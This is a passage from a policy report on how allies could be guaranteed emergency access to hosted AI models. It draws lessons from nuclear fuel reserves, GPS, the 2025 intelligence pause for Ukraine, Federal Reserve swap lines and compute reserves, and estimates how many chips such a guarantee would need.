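Governments later set up reserves for countries without enrichment plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, owns a bank of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly enough for one load of a large reactor. Its board approved the bank in 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions, and the uranium arrived in 2019. Voluntary contributions of about $150 million, including $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett, paid for the bank. A country can buy from it if a disruption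 has stopped its supply, it can't get fuel on the market or from another government, and it has a clean record with the inspectors. The IAEA's director general decides on requests, so no supplier has a veto.

The United States keeps a larger reserve, the American Assured Fuel Supply, which holds about 230 tonnes, enough to refuel a large reactor about six times. It opened the reserve in 2011 with fuel made by diluting surplus weapons uranium. Buyers must show that they cannot get fuel on the market and must pay the market price. The US Department of Energy decides who gets the fuel.

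No country is publicly known to have drawn on either nuclear fuel reserve, or to have given up an enrichment programme because of them. Reactor operators have needed these reserves less than a hospital would need emergency AI, because a reactor runs for a year or more between refuellings, which gives its owner time to look for another seller.

### Satellite navigation

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American military satellites whose civilian signal anyone can receive. From 1990 the Pentagon deliberately made that signal less accurate, so a civilian receiver could be wrong by up to about 100 metres while military receivers stayed precise. It called this selective availability.

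The blurring soon caused problems for the US government itself. American troops in the 1991 Gulf War were short of military receivers and used civilian ones, so the Pentagon turned the blurring off during the war. Later in the decade, the US Coast Guard broadcast corrections that undid much of the blurring for ships near the coast. In 1996 President Clinton promised to end the practice within ten years, and he did so in May 2000, noting that the military had shown it could instead deny the signal in a particular region.

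The United States had already told the United Nations' civil aviation organisation in 1994 that it would provide the signal free of charge and give at least six years' notice before ending it. Congress later required the Defense Department by law to keep the civilian service running worldwide. Clinton's decision went further in practice, though a successor could have reversed it with a command to the satellites. In September 2007 the government announced that it would buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without selective availability, the feature that had blurred the signal worldwide. This would make it harder for a later president to bring back the blurring. The first GPS III satellite went into orbit in 2018.

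Airlines, shipping companies and phone makers around the world had built GPS into their products by then, so they evidently trusted it. The European Union nevertheless paid billions of euros for its own system, Galileo, which it approved in 2002 and opened to users in 2016. The Pentagon lobbied European defence ministers against it. European governments wanted the industrial work and objected to depending on a foreign military for a service that their power grids and airports used. Removing selective availability did not resolve either issue, because the United States still owned the satellites and could jam the signal locally.

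Galileo failed for most of a week in July 2019, but most users hardly noticed because their receivers switched to GPS. The United States and the European Union had agreed in 2004 to make the two systems' signals compatible. Europe built Galileo to be independent of GPS, but its everyday benefit is that receivers can use either system when the other fails.

### Satellite images for Ukraine

Ukraine had no guarantee of supply. It had been receiving American intelligence since before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, along with commercial satellite images through an American government programme. A ten-year security agreement signed in June 2024 mentioned intelligence sharing in general terms but did not commit the United States to any particular service.

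On 28 February 2025 President Trump and President Zelensky argued in front of reporters in the White House. Within days the United States paused military aid, and on 5 March the head of the CIA confirmed that the country had paused intelligence sharing too. The satellite company Maxar said the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts in its satellite image programme. The United States resumed military aid and intelligence sharing on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

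The US president alone decided to pause intelligence sharing with Ukraine, gave almost no notice, and got the concession he wanted within about a week. Ukrainian troops were losing ground in Russia's Kursk region at the time, and it is unclear how much the pause contributed. France said it would keep providing its own intelligence, but no European country could replace everything the United States supplied. Ukraine kept the images it had already downloaded, though photographs of a moving front go out of date in days.

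Of these cases, this one is the most similar to hosted AI because the user had an account, the company obeyed its government, and the user could not have saved anything in advance that would have replaced the service.

### Which features could AI access copy?

| Supply | Trigger | Who decided | Ever used? | Who held the supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shared among IEA members | Loss of 7% of normal consumption | Secretariat, unless a large majority objected | Not in its first twenty years | Mostly the members themselves |
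| American oil for Israel | Israel could not buy enough, paid too much or lost a main supplier | Both governments, after Israel gave notice | Never before it lapsed in 2014 | Sellers on the world market and the United States |
| IAEA fuel bank | Supply disrupted and no other source | IAEA director general | No known case | IAEA, in Kazakhstan |
| American Assured Fuel Supply | Supply disrupted and no other source | US Department of Energy | No known case | United States |
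| Civilian GPS | None, since the signal is always on | US president | In constant use | US military |
| Images for Ukraine | None | US president | Withdrawn for about a week in 2025 | US government and Maxar |

The promises that changed behaviour most either put the supply in the user's hands or, as with GPS, delivered it every day. AI access can easily be provided every day too, but a model's answers can't be stored in advance. The nearest thing to a stockpile is a local copy of the model's weights, which becomes outdated, whereas oil stored in 2020 burns as well as new oil. Woodward and Rogoyski cite British tests in which the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated cyber-attack as the best one eighteen months earlier. A stored model would keep a hospital's routine work going, but would help much less against an attacker with a new one.

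According to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, a member may count oil stored abroad towards its 90-day reserve requirement only if the two governments have an agreement that guarantees access in a crisis. By that standard, a ministry's contract with OpenAI would not count as a reserve, because the American government has not signed an agreement guaranteeing access.

The oil treaty's trigger is the most worth copying, because sharing went ahead unless a large majority objected. An AI agreement could likewise restore service to listed users as soon as a technical body confirmed that they had lost it, and settle disputes afterwards. It would have to work much faster, because the treaty's procedure could take up to 24 days, longer than the 18 days that American controls on Anthropic's models lasted in June 2026. Israel's agreement improved on the IEA's by adding a price test, and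 the trigger in an AI agreement would similarly need to cover severe usage limits and new models that allies never received, as well as a complete loss of service.

Changing domestic law in advance is just as easy to copy. The exemption for Israel did this for Alaskan oil. Under American law, certain export restrictions also do not prevent the government from sending oil to other countries once the IEA has activated sharing, according to OpenJurist's *Authorities With Respect to International Energy Program*. A similar clause in export-control law could exempt listed allied hospitals and cyber-defence agencies whenever an agreed trigger is met. The list would have to be short, because a provider short of chips has to take them from another customer. By contrast, Israel's oil was a tiny share of American consumption, and a central bank can create the dollars it lends abroad through a swap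 line.

Unlike the oil arrangements, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank handles a dangerous product, so it stores uranium enriched too little for a bomb and sells only to countries that pass inspection. Inspection would work quite well for AI, since an independent body could check an ally's security before an emergency, and the ally would not have to meet the unpublished criteria of the American whitelist. Supplying a weaker version would work only in part. Most reactors don't need weapons-grade uranium, but a team looking for software flaws needs a model with much the same abilities as an attacker does. A reserve model with strong safeguards could therefore serve hospitals and ministries, but the cyber-defence agencies that most need the strongest model would still depend on a government's judgement that it was safe to share.

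GPS III suggests a way to limit that judgement without abolishing it. The United States gave up a means of giving civilians a worse signal than its own forces, but kept the power to deny the signal where it saw a threat. The equivalent for AI would be to run listed allied users on the same service as American critical users, with no way to cut off only the foreign ones. Washington could still withdraw a dangerous model, but it would have to withdraw it from American hospitals too. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic had no way to cut off only foreign users. The government's list of exempt American organisations soon provided one, and a provider that collects users' nationality is building another.

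An untested guarantee may also fail for simple reasons, such as an expired password or an official who doesn't know the procedure. The IEA has held regular emergency exercises since 2002, in which officials practise exchanging data by email and then meet in Paris to work through an invented crisis. An AI guarantee would be cheaper to rehearse. A ministry could switch off its usual model for a day, invoke the agreement, and time how long the replacement took to answer.

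## What do dollar swap lines show about standing and temporary access?

During the 2020 pandemic, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, supplied dollars to some allies through standing swap lines and to others through temporary ones, so the two can be compared directly. Under a swap line, the Fed gives a foreign central bank dollars in exchange for that bank's own currency, and the two banks reverse the exchange on an agreed date.

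Banks outside the United States owed nearly $18 trillion in dollars in 2024, according to Money and Banking's *Central Bank Liquidity Swaps*. Those that borrow for short periods have to keep finding new lenders, and in a panic lenders stop lending. The European Central Bank can give a French bank as many euros as it needs, but it cannot create dollars. Without help, the French bank would have to sell its American assets quickly, which would push down their prices and spread the panic to the United States. The Federal Reserve therefore lends abroad largely to protect American markets.

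### How a swap line works

Suppose banks in the euro area are short of $100 million when a euro costs $1.25 (the figures are invented). Choi, Goldberg and colleagues (2022), of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describe six steps.

1. The ECB auctions dollars on a schedule that the Fed has already approved. Banks bid for them and offer euro bonds as security.
2. The ECB asks the Fed for the $100 million that the banks have bid for.
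3. The Fed credits the ECB with $100 million, and the ECB credits the Fed with €80 million. The ECB passes the dollars to the banks.
4. The banks use the dollars to pay their debts, lend to customers or build up cash.
5. A week later the banks repay the dollars with interest and get their bonds back.
6. The ECB returns the $100 million to the Fed with interest and gets back its €80 million.

At 3.6% a year, the week's interest is $70,000. The Fed sets the rate slightly above the normal market rate so that banks borrow elsewhere once they can.

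If the euro falls to $1.20 during the week, the Fed still gets its $100 million, because both sides agreed in advance on the rate for swapping the currencies back. If the borrowing bank also fails and the ECB can sell the bank's pledged bonds for only €80 million, that money buys $96 million, and the ECB must cover the other $4 million. The Federal Reserve's *Frequently asked questions* explains that the foreign central bank decides who may borrow and what security to accept, and that the Fed has no contract with the borrowers. The Fed thus leaves the choice of users and the risk of their default to the institution that knows them best.

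### Standing and temporary lines

In December 2007 the Fed opened swap lines of $20 billion for the ECB and $4 billion for Switzerland. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, it extended the network to fourteen central banks in about six weeks and removed the limits for the ECB, Britain, Japan and Switzerland. These lines were temporary, and the Fed closed them all in February 2010. Three months later a debt crisis in Europe led it to reopen five. In October 2013 the Fed and those five central banks made the lines standing, to reduce uncertainty about whether and when they would be renewed.

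In 2020, central banks with standing swap lines could get dollars sooner than those that needed temporary ones. According to Brookings' *What are Federal Reserve swap lines?*, the ECB, which had a standing line, drew $36.3 billion for seven days on 18 March. The next day, the Fed announced temporary lines for nine other central banks. All nine had held lines in 2008, so temporary access in one crisis seems to have made it easier to get in the next. The Fed first opened the nine lines for about six months, then extended them three times.

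| | Lines of 2007–10 | Standing lines since 2013 | Temporary lines of 2020–21 | Repo facility since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 14 central banks | Britain, Canada, the euro area, Japan, Switzerland | Australia, Brazil, Denmark, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden | Most foreign central banks with an account at the Fed, after approval |
| Limit | None for four banks from October 2008; fixed sums for the others | None | $30 billion or $60 billion each | US Treasury securities held at the Fed, or a lower limit agreed with the Fed |
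| End date | February 2010 | None | December 2021 | None since July 2021 |
| Use | $598 billion at the peak | Most of the $449 billion peak in May 2020 | Under $50 billion at the peak | Little at first; $60 billion by Switzerland in 2023 |
| Each draw | The Fed could refuse | On an agreed schedule, though the Fed may refuse | On an agreed schedule, though the Fed could refuse | Any day, within the limits |

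Japan and the euro area accounted for about 82% of the dollars outstanding when swap line use peaked in 2020. Canada has never drawn on its line, and Brazil never used either of its temporary ones. A central bank that never draws can still benefit if its country's banks and their lenders panic less because the line exists. *The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines* (Sheets, Truman and Lowery, 2018) reports that Mexico's central bank made this argument when it asked for a line in 2008. Its three authors had been senior officials at the Fed or the Treasury during the crisis.

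### Why the Fed refused some applicants

In October 2008, Fed staff proposed swap lines for Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore. They told the Fed's policy committee that these countries were large enough economically or financially for their troubles to spill over into the United States, that their governments had run prudent policies, and that a line would probably help (Federal Open Market Committee transcript, 2008).

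These four had tighter terms than the richer countries. Each could draw up to $30 billion, but only $5 billion at a time and with separate approval. If one failed to repay, the Fed could take other assets that its central bank held in New York.

The Fed had turned down Iceland, and Sheets and colleagues cite a report that Chile, Indonesia, Peru and the Dominican Republic also asked without success. Treasury and State Department officials had warned of a "pile on" if the Fed went beyond the four. When a member asked whether other countries had approached the Fed, Sheets answered that staff had done "everything we possibly can to discourage it", according to Quartz's *Behind the scenes during the Federal Reserve's wildest year*. Personal ties between central bankers partly explain who got a line, according to *Bankers' Trust*, a book about their cooperation.

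None of the three criteria measured how badly a country needed dollars. Iceland's banks were collapsing that month, but this posed little danger to the United States. A small ally asking for emergency AI access could likewise need it desperately when the supplier has little interest of its own in providing it.

Donald Kohn, then the Fed's vice-chairman, later said that judging other countries' policies had put the committee in an "uncomfortable" position. At the October meeting Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, had suggested avoiding such judgments by lending to any other country that pledged enough US Treasury debt as collateral. Kohn objected that requiring this collateral would stigmatise the borrowers.

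The Fed adopted a similar idea in March 2020, when it opened a repo facility. A foreign central bank sells Treasury securities to the Fed for dollars and agrees to buy them back the next day, and it can renew the deal each day. If it fails to repay, the Fed keeps the securities. The facility therefore suits a country that has already saved in dollars, whereas a swap line gives a country dollars on top of its savings.

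### Did the lines work?

The strongest evidence comes from South Korea. In 2008 its central bank lent dollars to Korean banks both from its own reserves and from its Fed swap line. Sheets and colleagues summarise a study by Naohiko Baba and Ilhyock Shim, who found that the loans from the Fed line eased strain in the market where banks swap won for dollars, while the loans from reserves did not. Baba and Shim suggest this was because lending from reserves left the country with fewer dollars to use if things got worse.

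The limits on the swap lines also mattered. Another study that Sheets and colleagues cite found that the premium banks paid for dollars narrowed substantially only after the Fed made its largest lines unlimited on 13 October 2008. But the US government announced guarantees and new capital for banks the next day, so the unlimited lines may not have caused all of the narrowing.

The evidence is weaker for countries that did not draw on their lines. Investors charged less to insure the debt of the four emerging economies after the Fed announced their lines. But they also charged somewhat less to insure other emerging economies' debt, and the decline had begun before the announcement.

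Choi and colleagues report similar results for 2020. Currencies whose central banks had swap lines were under significantly less strain in the first weeks of the pandemic, and the others caught up after the repo facility opened. The arrival of the dollars calmed markets more than the announcements did. Choi and colleagues caution that governments and central banks took many measures at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one.

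### The cost of a dependable backstop

When the Fed first debated swap lines in 2007, some worried about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will cover the loss. Sheets and colleagues think the price of the loans was enough to contain it, because banks repaid in early 2009 almost as quickly as they had borrowed the previous autumn.

Ding, Lewis and Zeng (2024) study what happens between crises in *Intermediated Dollar Lending of Last Resort*. They find that foreign banks that can count on swap lines take on more dollar debt and buy more dollar assets. Their central banks hold fewer dollar reserves, because reserves are expensive to keep and the Fed's line can replace them. In a model of this behaviour, each bank ignores how its borrowing makes a future dollar shortage worse for everyone. Ding, Lewis and Zeng call the result a "policy ratchet effect", in which a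 temporary rescue leads to permanent dependence.

The two findings are compatible. A high price during a crisis gives banks a reason to repay promptly, but it does little to stop them building up dollar debts in the calm years before. The Fed also has trouble threatening to withhold help, just as a government ends up protecting houses once people have built them on a flood plain. Ding and colleagues' work is preliminary. Private investors replaced foreign governments as holders of US Treasury securities during the 2010s, as their model predicts, but Ding and colleagues do not claim that swap lines caused the change.

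Something similar could happen with AI. A cyber-defence agency with guaranteed access would have less reason to pay for a second supplier or to keep staff who can work without the model. If many agencies did this, a single failure would send all of them to the emergency reserve at once. The guarantee would then need to be larger than estimates based on the agencies' earlier behaviour. Requiring a tested fallback for membership would reduce the problem.

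### Swap lines as a reward for allies

The Treasury can also lend dollars abroad from its Exchange Stabilization Fund without asking Congress or the Fed. The $20 billion swap line it gave Argentina in 2025 was the fund's first loan to a foreign government since 2002, according to the Atlantic Council's *What swap, Gulf?*. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, is an ideological ally of President Trump and was facing a currency crisis and legislative elections at the time.

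In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) raised the idea of getting a dollar swap line. During its war with the United States, Iran had attacked the UAE, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had cut the UAE's oil income. The UAE's central bank governor discussed a line with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and with Fed officials. The Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Asks U.S. for a Wartime Financial Lifeline* reports that Emirati officials called the idea precautionary. They also argued that Trump's decision to attack Iran had drawn them into the conflict, and said they might have to sell oil in Chinese yuan if dollars ran short. Some American officials thought the Fed's committee was unlikely to approve a line.

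Bessent said that other Gulf allies had also asked for swap lines. He argued that the lines would keep dollar markets orderly and prevent a disorderly sale of American assets, according to Reuters' *Bessent* (2026). He later said they would also strengthen "dollar dominance", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Casts Potential New Swap Lines as Boost to Dollar's Role* (2026). But the UAE had about $270 billion in foreign reserves, and the Atlantic Council noted that Gulf countries had large dollar assets they could borrow against without selling.

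The UAE's trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, said a dollar swap line was "an elite matter" and had nothing to do with a bailout, and named the Fed's five standing partners. *Trump turned the dollar into a foreign policy tool* (Bove, 2026) reported in mid-June that the US and the UAE had not struck a deal. The UAE apparently would have valued a line as a sign of rank, even if it never borrowed.

OMFIF's *US-UAE swap would be political, not financial* (2026) contrasts these requests with the emerging-market lines of 2008 and 2020, which the Fed gave only to the strongest performers. Diplomacy did come up in the Fed's discussions, although Axios' *How a swap line for Persian Gulf allies would break with the past* says geopolitics was not an explicit part of its reasoning in the transcripts of 2007 and 2008. In October 2008 the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, told the committee that the Secretaries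 of the Treasury and State both thought these were the right four countries, from an economic and "a diplomatic perspective". Another member called Mexico a national security risk. But the Fed started from the danger to the American economy, and it gave no line to friendly governments that posed no such danger.

In *Taking geopolitically motivated US swap lines too far would harm the dollar*, Mazarei and Obstfeld (2026) argue that the Treasury should lend when foreign policy is the main motive, and the Fed when global financial stability is at stake. They think this separation needs formal rules because nobody can now assume officials will respect the laws, customs and understandings between governments that used to restrain political lending to some degree. The size of the Treasury's fund also limits political lending. The Atlantic Council puts the fund's usable assets at a little over $40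 billion, and the existing lines for Argentina and Mexico could take $29 billion of that.

### Would the standing lines hold?

In March 2025 Reuters reported that European officials had begun to discuss informally whether they could still rely on the Fed for dollars. Its six sources thought the Fed was highly unlikely to refuse, and the Fed had given no sign that it would, but their trust in the American government had fallen because of its other policies. The economist Robert McCauley quotes the report in Asia Times, along with a private message about air strikes in Yemen in which Vice President JD Vance wrote that he hated "bailing out Europe again".

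Only the Federal Open Market Committee or Congress can change the swap lines, as McGeever explains in *Fed independence spotlight shines on dollar swap lines*. A president can press the committee, but the White House cannot cancel the lines itself. Sheets, who helped set up the lines, said in an interview for Ryser's *Fed Firm On Swap Lines, If Independent* that the Fed regards them as part of monetary policy and would "scream bloody murder" if anyone used them as leverage. He did not think they were in jeopardy as long as the Fed stayed independent.

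The Fed's independence is less secure than it was. Money and Banking notes that the Federal Open Market Committee reviews its rules every year and that a president can appoint a majority of its voters. Kevin Warsh, who became chair in 2026, told the Senate that Fed officials are not entitled to "the same special deference" on international finance as on interest rates, according to Bove. A standing line has no end date, but the Fed can still end it or refuse a draw, so the independence of the people who run it protects allies more than its written terms do.

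As a substitute for Fed lines, McCauley proposes that the fourteen central banks that have held them lend dollars to one another. Together these banks own about $1.9 trillion in safe American assets, roughly three times the most they have ever borrowed from the Fed. He accepts that this arrangement would be inferior. The pool would be finite, and most of it is in securities that the banks would have to sell or borrow against during a panic. Korea's experience suggests that lenders would not treat such a pool as equivalent to a Fed line.

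### How far does the comparison with compute hold?

An AI guarantee would resemble McCauley's pool much more than the Fed. The Fed can create dollars in any quantity, so no central bank with an unlimited line has reason to hurry. Suppose ten ministries share a reserve of 100 units of compute and each will need 15 in a bad week. The first six to draw get all they need, the seventh gets 10 and the last three get nothing, so a ministry that expects trouble has reason to draw early. Separate limits, like those on the temporary swap lines, would stop the rush but leave every ministry with 10 units when it needs 15.

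Emergency AI access also cannot be repaid the way a swap line is. The Fed's swap partners returned its dollars with interest, and its lending abroad did not leave American banks with fewer dollars. When a provider serves a foreign hospital for a week, it can use the chips for other customers afterward, but it cannot recover the computing time. It can charge the hospital, and a price slightly above the normal rate would discourage routine use, as it does for dollars, but the payment does not help an American customer who had to wait.

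The largest difference between swap lines and AI access is the harm that misuse can do. In 2008, Sheets told a committee member that the Fed could lose money on a swap only if three unlikely things happened together: the borrowing bank defaulted, its central bank refused to pay, and the currency the Fed held fell sharply. Even then, the Fed would lose only money. Someone who uses a frontier model to break into a power grid can hurt people who had no part in the agreement, and collateral would not undo that harm. A producer state is therefore right to be more careful about its list of users than the Fed needs to be.

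The United States also has less self-interest in guaranteeing AI access than in lending dollars, but it has some. The Fed lends because trouble at a foreign bank reaches American markets within days. If a Danish hospital loses its AI system for processing records, few Americans will notice. But when an allied team hunts for flaws in widely used software, its warnings protect American users too, as CERT Polska's did for owners of MikroTik routers. A promise of emergency access would be easiest to believe for this kind of work.

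Finally, AI has no equivalent of the Federal Reserve. The officials who cut off and restored access in 2026 would also be responsible for any standing arrangement, and they could treat it as another favour to grant or withdraw. The arrangement would be more credible under a body with its own legal mandate and leaders who had some protection from dismissal, but Congress would have to create that body.

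### Which terms could an AI arrangement copy?

The most useful feature of the standing swap lines is probably their fixed list of members. In March 2020 nobody had to debate whether the euro area deserved dollars. But a fixed list excludes some countries in real need, so the Fed's repo facility matters too. It is open to most central banks with collateral to pledge, whatever the Fed thinks of their governments' policies. An AI arrangement could likewise have a short list of full members and a second scheme, with stricter limits, for any critical user that passes a security inspection.

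The Fed publishes its swap line terms and reports every week how much each central bank has borrowed. Borrowers know the price before they need the money, and outsiders can see whether the Fed is still lending. The American list of trusted AI partners comes with neither published terms nor usage reports. Reports on AI access would have to leave out some details, such as which hospital is under attack, but total use by country would reveal little.

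The Fed does not quite offer central banks access without fresh approval. It approves a schedule of auctions in advance for its swap partners but keeps the right to refuse any draw. Its repo facility comes closer, because an approved central bank can borrow on any day and the Fed checks only that the request is within the limits. An AI provider could similarly vet an agency once, agree on limits and then serve it automatically. The provider would then have to act deliberately to refuse a request, and a deliberate refusal is easier to see and protest than a request that nobody answers.

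AI access agreements should also copy the swap lines' use of an intermediary. A national cyber-defence agency could hold the agreement, decide which of its country's hospitals and grid operators get access, and monitor their use, since it knows them far better than a provider in California does. Bernanke defended the division of labour in swap lines on the same grounds. The agency could also pay for the compute and put up a deposit that it would lose if one of its users broke the rules. But unlike the ECB, which bears the loss when a bank it lends to fails, the agency could not take on all of the risk. The provider would still need a way to stop one dangerous user without cutting off everyone else.

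## Where would emergency compute come from, and who would be served first?

A provider that owes an ally emergency access has to find chips, whereas the Federal Reserve can create the dollars when a foreign central bank draws on a swap line. The provider can keep some chips idle, take some from customers whose work can wait, or rely on other owners to lend theirs.

Chips were scarce in 2026, even for the American government. In May, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the leaders of Congress about a "strategic compute shortage". He asked them to secure a dedicated federal supply of chips, data centres and technical staff, which he compared to the country's emergency oil reserve. OpenAI would benefit, since the government would presumably run OpenAI's models on those machines. But other evidence also suggests a shortage, including the 60% rise in H100 rents and the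 usage limits that interrupted most companies using Claude. Woodward and Rogoyski say the rush of AI investment has caused shortages of memory chips as well as processors. Lehane also notes that models improve within months, while new compute takes much longer to install. A provider therefore can't add compute in time for an emergency, so any capacity it promises must already exist.

### Voluntary pledges in the pandemic

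The best example of lending compute is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which gave researchers free use of some of the world's fastest computers. *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) is an account by people who helped run it. IBM began sounding out other computer owners on 11 March 2020 and approached the White House on 17 March. The first research project started on 26 March.

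The organisers managed this by using a short statement of intent instead of contracts. Under it, members would provide machines and expertise for free, at their own risk and without liability to one another. Within months the group had 43 members, including American national laboratories, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and institutions in Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland and Britain. Together they offered more than 50,000 graphics processors, the type of chip that also runs AI models.

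Researchers applied through a system that the National Science Foundation already used for nearly 2,000 requests a year. Scientists judged each proposal on its likely benefit, its feasibility, the team's experience, whether it needed a supercomputer and how much computing it required. A committee of machine owners then matched it to a computer, and the host site usually opened an account in a day or two. The consortium reviewed over 200 proposals and supported more than 115 projects. One project predicted demand for hospital beds in Californian counties, and another modelled how two patients could share a ventilator.

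Brase and colleagues call the consortium's direct effect on the pandemic mixed. Projects close to patient care did worse than basic science, partly because their teams had less experience with supercomputers, rules restricted the use of patient data, and the consortium had weak links to front-line medicine. Because it had no contracts, the consortium could support only open, publishable work, which would exclude confidential hospital records and live cyber defence. It also had no shared accounting system, so its managers knew little about how much computing anyone used.

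The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a White House plan for improving the response to future emergencies, acknowledges that diverting the machines also delayed other research. The delay was tolerable because many of the machines were public and their owners allocated time by application. The consortium stopped taking requests in May 2022.

A provider in 2026 would have to give up paying customers to lend machines, and it would probably be less willing to do so after an attack on one ally's power grid than it was during a worldwide pandemic. The machines would also need to hold the right model to provide emergency AI access, which can be arranged in advance. Lehane cites Los Alamos National Laboratory, which ran OpenAI's o3 model on its own supercomputer, Venado, in 2025. But the laboratory had the computer ready before the model arrived,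 and OpenAI had agreed to put the model there.

Europe's version of the consortium came from PRACE, a supercomputing partnership that had long intended to create a fast track for crises and opened one because of the pandemic (Medical Xpress, 2021).

### The reserve that America designed

The 2021 White House plan was meant to match the consortium's speed without relying on improvisation. It was modeled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines agree to provide aircraft to the military in a crisis. Airlines join because membership makes them eligible for peacetime government business. The Pentagon has called up their planes, most recently in 2021 to help evacuate people from Afghanistan.

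The plan recommends that the government pay the operators of federally funded computers to install about 20% extra capacity. The operators would use the extra machines for normal work in ordinary times. In an emergency, they would hand over a much larger share of the whole system, displacing other work. The extra capacity would compensate them for this disruption.

A programme office costing about $2 million a year would write the criteria for activation and hold an exercise at least once a year. A separate federal body would approve each activation. The computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise, one of seven organisations and individuals that had sent advice, argued that members should not be free to opt out when their machines matched a need. It also warned that a crisis could disable the reserve's own computers. For AI, this warning applies most to a provider that keeps its emergency chips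 in the same data centre as everything else.

The plan has made little progress. In August 2024 twenty experts, mostly from government agencies, discussed how the reserve would respond to a gas spill in the Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. Cohen and Patel (2024), in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*, record that the reserve was not yet operating. Participants had not decided whether it should serve large crises or small ones, or whether it should support emergency operations or only research. The agencies' lack of legal authority was a major obstacle, and Cohen and Patel urge the government to resolve this before a crisis. The latest item on the pilot office's page at NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, is a workshop in March 2025.

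Congress has shown more interest in computing for everyday research than for emergencies. A bill to establish a national pool of AI computing had passed committee by June 2026 (House Science Committee, *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act*, 2026). Nagar and Eaves estimate in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (2025) that the existing pilot offers the equivalent of roughly 5,000 H100 chips, which they think is too little for American researchers alone.

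### How many chips would an emergency take?

Suppose an allied country lists 20,000 critical staff, such as hospital doctors, grid engineers and cyber-defence analysts. Each gives the model 40 tasks a day, and each task uses 50,000 tokens, counting the text the model reads and writes. That makes 40 billion tokens a day, or about 463,000 a second. If one chip handles 1,000 tokens a second, the average load needs 463 chips. Because people work at the same hours, peak load is perhaps four times the average, which takes about 1,850 chips.

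At a rent of $3 per chip per hour, keeping those chips idle all year costs about $49 million, while taking them from other work for a 14-day emergency costs about $1.9 million.

The weakest assumption is the speed of 1,000 tokens a second per chip. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures for one day in February 2025, when it processed 776 billion tokens on about 1,800 H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for export to China. That is nearly 5,000 tokens a second per chip, or about 2,800 without the 342 billion tokens of text that the system had already processed and stored. A larger frontier model would run more slowly on the same chips, while newer chips would run it faster. The assumed speed is therefore a cautious guess that could be too high or too low.

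The price estimate is more reliable. DeepSeek valued its chips at $2 an hour, and raising that by 60%, in line with H100 rents, gives $3.20. Newer chips cost more per hour but also do more work.

The number of tokens per task could change the answer most. An AI agent that searches a large program for flaws takes many steps and may use millions of tokens. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

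| Case | Chips needed at peak | Idle for a year | Taken from other work for 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 1,850 | $49 million | $1.9 million |
| 5,000 tokens a second per chip | 370 | $10 million | $0.4 million |
| 250 tokens a second per chip | 7,400 | $195 million | $7.5 million |
| Rent of $4.80 an hour | 1,850 | $78 million | $3 million |
| 500,000 tokens per task | 18,500 | $487 million | $18.7 million |

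For comparison, NATO's communications agency, a large organization and a heavy user, used 300 billion tokens in its peak month, or about 10 billion a day. The example assumes four times that, which seems ample for a small country in 2026, though probably not for long.

Even the 1,850 chips are few by industry standards. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought about 485,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation in 2024. A large provider that refused to find 1,850 for an ally could not easily blame a shortage. A shortage would be a more plausible reason if ten allies asked at once, or if one ally's tasks needed more compute.

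### Taking chips from work that can wait

On these figures, displacement looks about 26 times cheaper than an idle reserve, but they value the displaced work at its rent, and the customer who loses the chips may lose much more. Even if the provider paid that customer ten times the rent in compensation, a 14-day emergency would cost about $19 million, and two in a year would still cost less than a year of idle chips.

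The owner of a reserve can also rent it out on condition that customers give it up when asked. If they paid half price, the $49 million would fall to about $24 million. A commercial market for this already exists, since OpenAI and Anthropic both sell "batch" processing at half the usual price to customers who can wait up to 24 hours for their answers.

Batch work is the easiest to displace. The chips already hold the model, so the provider only has to pause one queue and serve another, which takes seconds. The provider could then slow the free version of its chatbot. Taking chips from the training of a new model is slower, because engineers must save the half-trained model, reconfigure the machines and load the model that users need. But training and experiments could free up the most compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which only about $2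 billion went on serving users.

An ally that relies on displacing a provider's batch work risks the provider keeping those chips for its own research. An idle reserve needs less trust, because an inspector can count the chips and time how quickly they start. A sensible contract could give the ally a small reserve that starts within minutes and the right to displace batch work within an hour. The ally would pay an annual fee for that right, so that the provider earns something before an emergency. Part of the reserve should be in another data centre, because pausing batch work does not help if the building has lost power. Neither source helps if a government forbids the service, because the ban would cover every chip.

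### Who can order a provider to reorder its queue?

The American government can already put its own orders first under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to perform contracts needed for national defence before all others. As Levin (2025) told a House subcommittee, administrations have used the Act to manage civilian as well as military production. Agencies attach a rating to an order, and the supplier must fill it before any unrated one. Orders for a few top programmes carry a DX rating, which puts them ahead of those with the ordinary DO rating. A supplier normally has ten to fifteen working days to accept or reject a rated order, but an agency responding to a disaster can demand an answer in as little as six hours.

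These ratings apply to computing services. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that an agency could use them to move to the front of the queue for Anthropic's ordinary hosted service. He calls this part of the Act well established and says agencies regularly use it to buy software and IT services. He was writing in February, after the defence secretary threatened to invoke the Act because Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

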